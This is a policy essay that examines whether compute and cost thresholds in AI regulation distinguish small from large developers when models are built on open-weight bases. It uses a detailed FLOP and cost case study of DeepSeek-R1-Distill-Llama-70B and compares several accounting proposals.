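# Can training-compute and training-cost thresholds tell small AI developers from large ones when models are built on open-source bases?

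## How training compute and cost are counted, and what thresholds are meant to do

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in an AI law. If training a model takes more operations than that, its developer has duties such as reporting, safety testing and protecting the model from theft. Below the threshold, the developer has fewer duties or none. A training-cost threshold works the same way but is set in dollars. Lawmakers want these thresholds to cover the models most likely to be dangerous without burdening small developers.

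Thresholds are easy to apply to a company that trains a model from scratch. Many developers now instead download a model that another company has published and train it further. Hooker, who was head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere when she wrote the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), observes in it that the most downloaded models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face are the ones best suited to further training. A start-up might spend $10,000 on a model that another company had already spent $10 million of computing to train. Whether the law treats that start-up as small or large depends on whether it counts the other company's computing as well as the start-up's own.

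### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, such as worked examples of how to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training".

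A base model is a trained model that someone uses to make another. It is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, though laws and companies often call this "open-source". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Model merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into one, sometimes by plain averaging, which takes almost no training. Models made in any of these ways are derived models. A derived model has two compute totals. The developer's own compute is the operations the developer ran or paid for. The cumulative compute also includes the operations spent on the earlier models, to the extent that a given rule counts them.

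### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. There are two usual ways to estimate the total.

One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing a token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

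The other starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 7.5 × 10^19.

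For pre-training, the two methods should roughly agree. RL is harder to count because much of the work is generating trial answers, mostly without updating the model's parameters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter for each token generated, instead of six, and adds two more if a reference copy of the model also reads the answers. Scoring the answers may require a separate model. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, splits RL compute into generating answers, updating the model and running the scorer, and recommends that developers publish this split along with the total.

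*Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, gives an example of a careful count using the machine-based formula. During every RL stage, 32 additional chips did nothing but score answers, and the developers counted them as a separate block for the full length of the stage. Multiplying parameters by training tokens would have left these chips out.

### From operations to dollars

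Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts operations to money by turning the machine-based formula round:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 70 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much, about $14 million.

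Every input except the operation count is open to argument. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8 bits at the same utilisation cuts the cost by about half. Utilisation is often well under 40%. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and only 5% to 20% for RL.

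| Assumption changed | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | 70 million | $2.00 | $140 million |
| Completed-rental price, October 2026 | 70 million | $2.74 | $192 million |
| Advertised price, October 2026 | 70 million | $3.53 | $248 million |
| 8-bit numbers | 35 million | $2.00 | $70 million |
| 15% utilisation | 187 million | $2.00 | $374 million |
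| 5% utilisation | 562 million | $2.00 | $1.12 billion |

Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10^26 operations costs $70 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour, a price they call rather optimistic. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each H100 would have to sustain 72% of its 16-bit peak speed, or about 36% of its 8-bit peak. The estimate also covers only the final pre-training run, not staff or experiments.

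Prices also rise and fall. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average price of $6.62 per H100 hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, which cuts the cost of the same 10^26 operations from $465 million to $197 million. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which alone adds about $46 million to the cost of the run. The long-term trend is downward. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a figure of 1.37 times more computing per dollar each year. If that holds, training that now costs $140 million will cost about $29 million in five years, and much smaller companies will be able to afford enough computing to cross a fixed FLOP threshold.

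### One number for two purposes

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives two purposes for these thresholds. They can identify models whose performance suggests danger, and because training an advanced model costs millions of dollars, they can do so without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers.

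When a single firm trained each model from start to finish, it was reasonable to expect one compute count to suggest both how capable the model was and whether its owner could afford lawyers and safety testers, because the firm had paid for all the computation that went into the model. Once a model passes from one developer to another, the total compute used to train it is no longer the same as the compute its latest developer used. A rule that counts the total can put a three-person company over the threshold because of the base model it downloaded, while a rule that counts only the developer's own compute can exempt a very capable model because its last developer did little of the training.

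The first legal thresholds were set before this problem became pressing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security for the model's parameters and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes a cumulative count that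 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. How much of other companies' earlier work to count is left to the Commission's later guidelines.

When Hooker wrote in 2024, no model in use met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and only a handful were set to meet the European threshold of 10^25. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. If a threshold spares small developers because almost nobody can reach it, it will spare them less reliably as more models pass it.

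### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. A cloud company can check the figure from its own records of chip use, without seeing the model or the data. With a given algorithm, a developer cannot cut compute without making the model worse, but it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular test with very little loss.

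They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked only through a chain of loose correlations: more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They conclude that crossing the threshold should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap or easy to lift later: notification, evaluation, a risk assessment and a few precautions. In their view, the evaluation results should determine what else the developer must do. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks.

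Their most important recommendation for derived models is to count only pre-training compute and leave out fine-tuning. They argued that research on scaling laws, the regularities that connect compute with performance, covered pre-training and provided no comparable basis for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at 200%. Finally, they considered counting it impractical, since many downstream developers may fine-tune the same base model many times, and all of them would have to measure, report and perhaps test again.

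Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute does not capture post-training improvements, and they cite estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommend that regulators allow for such gains when setting the threshold, and that evaluators fine-tune a model themselves to find out what it could do. This approach puts most of the burden on whoever did the pre-training, which helps small developers, but it depends on the original developer's tests anticipating how others will modify the model.

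### Hooker's objections

Hooker thinks the link between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Better data, distillation and new training methods account for much of this improvement. These comparisons are limited evidence about compute because they measure size in parameters. By the formula above, a model a tenth as large that trains on twenty times as much text uses twice the compute. The comparisons do show that a given effort keeps producing more capability.

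She also finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. The executive order's threshold for biological models illustrates the problem. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid it entirely by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Hooker also considers the method for counting compute badly underspecified. Developers release models between stages of training and others continue training them, which makes it harder to total the operations over a model's whole life. The rules gave no guidance on whether to count one model or all of them when several are averaged. They also didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, or products that chain several models together. She proposes a moving threshold that picks out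 the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This would keep up with the field, but developers would lose some of the certainty that Heim and Koessler value, since nobody can know before training where next year's cutoff will fall.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how modest a threshold's purpose is. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants compute alone to decide what a developer must do about a risky model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports using thresholds as a filter, at least until governments can evaluate models well themselves, because if developers only have to register, a wrong classification leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. The argument weakens as the duties grow, and the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before rules restrict deployment.

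### What the growth of reinforcement learning has changed

The claim that post-training compute is too small to matter has held up worst. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from ever larger pre-training runs to extensive RL on existing pre-trained models. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel (2026) described the leading labs as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". In the most striking case, the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a second-hand account. Counting only pre-training would miss more than half of the training compute for a model like that.

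This is one model, and Epoch AI cautions that the data on RL scaling are thin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts ordinary fine-tuning at typically under 1% of pre-training compute. So the 1% figure holds for a hobbyist or a small firm adapting a model to its own documents, but not for companies that do large-scale RL.

Researchers are beginning to publish the missing scaling laws for RL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several studies that fit curves relating RL compute to performance, including ScaleRL, which extrapolates from small experiments. This work has not yet produced a settled rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that RL should take a growing share of the budget as total compute rises. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share rises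 at first and then falls, and pre-training takes the largest share when all the stages compete for one budget. There is now some empirical basis for counting RL compute, but a regulator would struggle to say how much an operation of RL is worth relative to one of pre-training.

The impracticality argument has held up better. The Thomson accounts show that a developer can record its own post-training stage by stage, but not how to track post-training by the thousands of people who fine-tune the same base. One way around this is to set a separate threshold for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of proposed international AI agreements, includes a plan that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in total and post-training above 10^23.

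Two other changes support Hooker's argument. Distillation and the reuse of models let developers reach comparable capability with much less compute, which weakens the claim that a compute threshold is hard to get round. Developers can also now make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews imposes a duty based on that kind of computing.

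RL also makes the number of operations a less reliable guide to cost. Based on Epoch AI's utilisation figures, the same number of operations costs about two to three times as much in RL as in pre-training, because chips spend much of the time generating answers at low efficiency. A developer that spends its whole budget on RL for an open-weight base will therefore reach a dollar threshold well before the FLOP threshold that the standard conversion treats as equivalent.

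## DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B: one model with several possible training costs

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on answers from R1. The largest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, began as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The fine-tuning run that produced it probably cost between $5,000 and $20,000. Training the models it came from took about $20 million worth of computing, and including research and failed experiments could bring the total to hundreds of millions.

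### How DeepSeek made the model

The work started with V3, a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The company's paper on its reasoning models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek applied RL directly to the pre-trained V3, rewarding it for correct answers to maths, coding, science and logic questions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore took several thousand of R1-Zero's answers, had people and V3 rewrite them more clearly, fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on them, and ran RL again.

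DeepSeek then had the model at this stage answer a large set of questions several times each, and kept only the correct, readable answers, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, some of them reused from V3's training. It fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on this collection and ran one more round of RL to produce the finished R1. It also fine-tuned Llama on the same collection to produce DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

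Llama's new training data therefore came from an unfinished version of R1, and a strict count of the work behind the distilled model would leave out R1's last stages. DeepSeek doesn't report the cost of those stages separately, but everything it did after R1-Zero, apart from creating the data, cost only $82,000, so including them makes little difference.

### Operations and dollars for each step

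DeepSeek has not published chip-hours for the final run, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to reconstruct it. The collection held 804,745 answers with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek trained on all of them two to three times:

two passes: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (8.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

three passes: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP

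This assumes that Llama splits text into roughly as many tokens as DeepSeek's models do. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which have the same peak speed as the H100. If it used them here too, the run took between 2,500 chip-hours (two passes at 40% utilisation) and 10,200 (three passes at 15%). At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek uses in its cost estimates, the run would have cost $5,000 to $20,000.

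DeepSeek reports the chip-hours and dollar cost of training R1, but not the number of operations (FLOP). R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for RL, this comes to between 3 × 10^22 and 1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The limit on the length of R1-Zero's answers provides a check on this range. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, and DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the cap, R1-Zero would have generated 211 billion tokens. At ten operations per active parameter per token (two for generation, two for the reference copy and six for the update), the upper limit for R1-Zero is 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Most answers must have been well below the cap, so the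 lower part of the range is more likely.

V3's pre-training is simpler, because only the 37 billion active parameters enter the formula:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports that this stage took 2.664 million chip-hours and cost $5.328 million. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, which brings the total cost to the widely quoted $5.576 million. Assuming the same number of operations per chip-hour, these extra stages raise V3's total compute to about 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

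For Llama, the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, gives 70 billion parameters and "15T+" tokens of pre-training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta reports 7.0 million chip-hours in a table on training hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, they are worth $14 million. Meta used its own cluster, so this figure is a market value rather than what it paid.

The card also gave a much larger figure of 39.3 million hours on H100 chips, which Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted on the day of release. For 6.3 × 10^24 operations, that would mean a utilisation of under 5%, which is far too low for pre-training, so the figure probably covers a whole family of Llama models, including one with 405 billion parameters. According to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model of the same size, took about 6 million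 hours on comparable chips for about 15 trillion tokens, which supports the figure of 7.0 million hours for Llama.

| Step | Who paid | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 pre-training | Meta | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | $14.0 million |
| V3, all stages | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero, R1 and data creation | DeepSeek | 0.3–1.0 × 10^23 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
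| Final fine-tuning of Llama | DeepSeek | 3.6–5.4 × 10^21 | 2,500–10,200 | $5,000–$20,000 |
| Sum | | 9.8 × 10^24 | 9.9 million | $19.9 million |

The final run accounts for about one operation in every 2,000.

### What the model cost under each counting rule

| What the rule counts | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 3.6–5.4 × 10^21 | $5,000–$20,000 |
| All of DeepSeek's own training runs | 3.5 × 10^24 | $5.9 million |
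| The whole ancestry, including Llama | 9.8 × 10^24 | $19.9 million |
| All research and development | unknown | perhaps $200 million to $1 billion |

Every compute total in this table is below the American threshold of 10^26. The total for the whole ancestry is only 2% below the EU threshold of 10^25. The true total could easily be above it, because Meta gives the number of training tokens only as "15T+", and 15.5 trillion would be enough to exceed the threshold. The total alone wouldn't settle DeepSeek's duties in the EU, because EU guidance has separate tests for distilled and modified models.

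An instruction to count the whole ancestry also leaves unclear where the ancestry stops. DeepSeek used an older model, V2.5, to write some of V3's fine-tuning answers. V2.5 has 21 billion active parameters, so including its training would push the sum over 10^25 if DeepSeek used as few as 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on more than 25 million machine-written examples and doesn't name the model that wrote them in the model card. If it was the 405-billion-parameter Llama, a count that includes teacher models would grow by another 3.8 × 10^25. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that V3's pre-training data, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody proposes to count OpenAI's training runs as part of V3, but training on those answers differs from deliberate distillation only in intent and degree.

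DeepSeek built R1 on the pre-trained V3, then used an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for the released V3. Adding R1's full cost to V3's would therefore count V3's pre-training twice.

Some rules might count the compute used to generate the training answers but not the compute used to train the model that wrote them. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, mentions synthetic data generation. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took about 3 × 10^20 operations, and including the discarded answers would make that a few times larger. Training V3 and R1 took around 10,000 times as much compute as generating the kept tokens. A distilled model's total therefore depends far more on whether a rule counts the teacher's training than on any detail of the final run.

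There is good evidence that the teacher's training contributes to what the student can do. DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 with and without reasoning examples distilled from R1. Adding the examples raised its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its score on a coding benchmark from 31.1% to 37.4%. Counting only the final training run would leave out all the work that produced those examples.

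### Appenzeller and Perault's two figures

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) use this model to argue that training cost can't separate small developers from large ones. They estimate that the final run cost "likely under $1000" and that a fuller count would be "closer to $1 billion". a16z invests in AI startups, which would benefit from the revenue thresholds they recommend instead.

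The $1,000 figure is too low. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, it pays for training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens. Appenzeller and Perault assume about a million answers, so the answers would have to average 1,700 tokens, and the model could be trained on each only once. DeepSeek's answers were three times as long, and the model was trained on each two or three times. Two passes over them would cost about $2,000 even at the chip's full 16-bit peak speed, which no real training run reaches. The error doesn't change whether the model crosses any cost threshold legislators have proposed, since those are in the millions.

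Appenzeller and Perault also confuse two training runs. They attach the price to the run that created R1 from V3, but they justify it by citing reasoning traces applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, which describes the fine-tuning of Llama. Making R1 from V3 meant RL on a model with 671 billion parameters, and it cost $294,000 including R1-Zero and the data. Anyone who takes their sentence literally will think R1 cost about 300 times less than it did. They also say the research behind the reasoning traces "very likely cost millions of dollars". Going by DeepSeek's figures, this is true only if the research includes V3's own training or a great deal of experimentation that DeepSeek did not report.

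They give no breakdown for the $1 billion. Elsewhere in the essay they estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If the full 90% applies to all the training in the ancestry, the total is ten times $19.9 million, or about $200 million. One way to get close to $1 billion is to use the 39.3 million chip-hours from Meta's card instead of the 7.0 million. Together with V3 and R1, these are worth about $84 million, and ten times that is about $845 million. The $1 billion figure is therefore possible, but reaching it this way counts research for a whole family of Llamas as part of this one model's cost, and most of that family's computing probably went into a model nearly six times as large.

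Most of their argument still holds with the corrected numbers. $200 million is 40,000 times $5,000, and a law that refers only to "training cost" could mean either figure. Legislators therefore need to specify which costs count, but this doesn't show that no cost threshold can work.

### Casper, Bailey and Schreier's seven principles

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose such a rule. Their main worry is that developers will move spending into whatever category the law leaves out. They propose seven principles:

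1. Count everything the developer spends on the project, in both money and computing. This includes preparing data, training a teacher for distillation, and training versions that the developer later throws away.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got for free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable, such as training it to refuse criminal requests.
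4. Allow reasonable estimates where nobody can practically get exact figures.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough. Otherwise a developer could lower its costs by replacing expensive human-written data with machine-written data, or lower its compute by doing the opposite.
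7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The first principle counts V3, R1-Zero, R1 and the final run, which total 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and $5.9 million. It should also count experiments for which DeepSeek has published no figures, so $5.9 million is a minimum. The company says its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and tests of V3's design, and it prepared for R1 by experimenting on a model with 30 billion parameters. If a16z's 90% figure held for DeepSeek, the full cost would be about $59 million.

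Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example of misleadingly narrow accounting. Its reported cost of under $6 million omitted the training of R1, its teacher, and they conclude that the real cost was "much greater". DeepSeek hadn't yet published R1's costs when they wrote, and the $294,000 it has since reported would add only about 5%. Their general point about teachers is sound, but V3 illustrates it poorly unless the unreported research was expensive.

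The second principle excludes the cost of training Llama. Casper and colleagues exempt open models and datasets partly because records of how others made them are often too poor to reconstruct the cost. They also argue that an open model's abilities are already available to anyone who downloads it, so a developer who builds on it should answer only for what it adds. Llama's licence is not fully open, since companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.3 came out need separate permission from Meta. The exemption still applies because the model is free for everyone else.

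A company could exploit the exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then downloading it again as a free resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. They also treat companies that formally work together as one developer. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the distilled Llama a month later, so V3 still counts. If DeepSeek had waited until August 2025 to start on the distilled model, both V3 and R1 would have been more than six months old. The count would have fallen from 3.5 × 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21, plus the compute used to generate the answers, even though the model would be the same.

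The result also depends on who makes the model. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, so a three-person startup could have used it to write a similar set of answers and then fine-tuned Llama on them. Creating the data cost DeepSeek $10,000, so the startup might have spent $15,000 to $30,000 in total and used fewer than 10^22 operations. It would have got V3, R1 and Llama free from others, so by these principles its model would count for several hundred times less compute than DeepSeek's, although the two models could be almost identical.

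That is a good result for anyone who wants the threshold to measure the developer's size, but the count is a poor measure of the model's risk. DeepSeek's other distilled models show this more clearly. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, and its final training run took about 10^20 operations. Yet its count under the first principle is 3.5 × 10^24, practically the same as the 70-billion-parameter model's, because both had the same teacher. Casper and colleagues recognize that closely related models raise difficulties and suggest that laws might regulate developers or whole families of models, but they leave the details to others. They also leave open what to do when someone continues training an open model that was already over the threshold.

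Two of the other principles are hard to apply. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, which it could probably deduct as pure risk reduction. But its last round of RL rewarded harmlessness, helpfulness and correct reasoning together, and an auditor could not cleanly separate the three. Casper and colleagues also exclude human labour from their definition of development, even though the case for a separate cost threshold depends partly on human-written data being expensive. It isn't clear whether they would count the wages of the people who rewrote R1-Zero's answers, or whether buying the same work from a data company would count as a purchase.

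### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower method

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, wants a count of operations that reflects how capable the finished model is. Its *Issue Brief* therefore excludes operations that don't affect that model. Developers leave out discarded versions and branches, as well as recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to save memory. All other operations count equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so V3's 8-bit operations count in full even though they made its training cheaper.

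The Forum also has a rule for systems built from several models. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them together, the compute used for all of them is added into one total. If the models only work side by side, as when a safety filter checks a chatbot's answers, each has its own total. The brief doesn't discuss distillation. V3 and R1 supplied text to Llama but no parameters, and DeepSeek never trained them jointly with it, so the most natural reading is that their compute doesn't count. The finished model does build on Llama's pre-training, but the Forum doesn't say whether pre-training counts when another company paid for it. If it does, the total is 6.3 × 10^24.

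On that reading, the Forum's method counts Meta's training compute and leaves out that of DeepSeek's teacher model, while Casper and colleagues' principles do the reverse. Each total is below 10^25, and only a rule that counts both comes close to that threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It has in mind small technical omissions, such as some of the minor calculations inside a model. Read literally, though, the rule could let a developer leave out whole stages of training, including those that made these models good at reasoning. The final fine-tuning is 0.07% of Llama's total. The work on R1-Zero and R1 is at most about 3% of V3's, yet it roughly doubled the score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1.

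The Forum also lets developers choose between two ways of measuring compute. The first uses the details of the model, as in the calculations above. The second multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed, without correcting for utilisation, and the Forum suggests it mainly for a first look. The second method gives 9.9 × 10^24 for V3 and 2.5 × 10^25 for Llama, three to four times the estimates from the first. Llama would therefore be well over the EU line by the second method but under it by the first.

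Finally, a developer with many versions of one foundation model would report only the best one every six months, which would spare companies a lot of repeated testing. Casper and colleagues object that the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work, and they note that the Forum represents the industry's interests. Their objection is strongest for discarded branches, because a company that trains ten versions and keeps the best has learned something from the other nine and shown that it can afford them. But if the purpose is to estimate what one model can do, counting the nine discarded versions would overstate that model's abilities.

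### Who could supply the missing figures

DeepSeek has the records for its own share of the work, including its unpublished experiments, but Meta's figures are harder to get. Nobody outside Meta knows the exact number of tokens, how much compute went into Llama's post-training, or which model wrote the 25 million examples. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open models are, found that Meta offers only an assurance of quality about the fine-tuning data. Meta's licence lets others modify Llama "as is" and doesn't oblige Meta to hand over any training records. Appenzeller and Perault ask how a startup would get definitive figures from the companies whose models it uses, and in most cases it would have no way to.

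A regulator has more options, since it could require the original developer to report. This works for a company like Meta if the law reaches it, but not for one that has closed or is in another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests also using cloud companies, which can estimate how much computing each customer uses. A customer's total usage sets an upper limit on any single training run, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the customer was doing. This would be a good check on a startup that rents chips for fine-tuning, but it wouldn't have helped with V3 or Llama, which DeepSeek and Meta trained on their own clusters. And a cloud company sees only the computing it sells, so it can't tell whether a customer's base model took 10^22 or 10^25 operations to train.

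That leaves estimates from published information, which can be quite accurate for operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, based on the model's size and a standard rule for how much data a model of that size needs. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours. The paper's cost estimate of $2.9 million is much further from DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price per hour.

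Estimates are less reliable for distillation, machine-written data, reward models and training for reasoning, which derived models depend on. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* observes that current rules often leave this work out of the count. Developers also publish less about it. For R1, the operation count above has a fourfold range even though DeepSeek reported the chip-hours.

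The closer the total is to a threshold, the more accurate the estimate needs to be. Even with the largest Llama added as a teacher, total compute would be less than half the 10^26 threshold. The $19.9 million estimate is also well below the $100 million training-cost threshold that Appenzeller and Perault discuss. But a developer that used the wrong one of Meta's two chip-hour figures and priced everything at the completed-rental rate of October 2026 would get about $116 million and conclude that the law applied to it.

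No estimate can settle whether the model crosses the 10^25 threshold, because the gap is 2% and the uncertainty about Llama's training data alone is larger than that. Casper and colleagues propose that regulators publish approved estimation methods and acceptable margins of error. A regulator could go further and set one official figure for each widely used base model, so that thousands of downstream developers would not each have to guess how many training tokens "15T+" means.

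## Merged, expanded and multi-part models: adding up compute without counting it twice

DeepSeek's distilled Llama took its parameters from a single earlier model, but a merged model takes them from several, and those models often share an ancestor. Adding up the parents' compute totals can therefore count the same pre-training run once for every parent built on it, while counting only the compute used for merging gives a total close to zero.

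### How developers combine weights

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models with the same architecture. For every parameter,

merged = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

where A and B are the parameter's values in the two models and λ is a number between 0 and 1. This generally works only when both models are fine-tunes of the same base, because corresponding parameters then still do similar jobs.

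Another method, task arithmetic, works with the changes that fine-tuning made. The developer subtracts the base from each fine-tuned model, multiplies each difference by a chosen weight, and adds the results back to the base:

merged = base + λ₁ × (A − base) + λ₂ × (B − base)

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a maths model and 0.47 in a Japanese model. With both weights set to 1, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03, or 0.53.

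The two changes in this example partly cancel, which can damage both skills. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, finds the direction of most of the change to each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Fisher-weighted merging gives each parent model more weight on the parameters that matter most to its own task, according to *Model Merging* (2026). The free toolkit MergeKit lets anyone apply the common methods. In early 2025, about 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard were merges, according to *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025).

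Averaging two models takes about three operations per parameter (two multiplications and an addition). For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 2.1 × 10^11 operations, about as many as the model uses to process one or two tokens.

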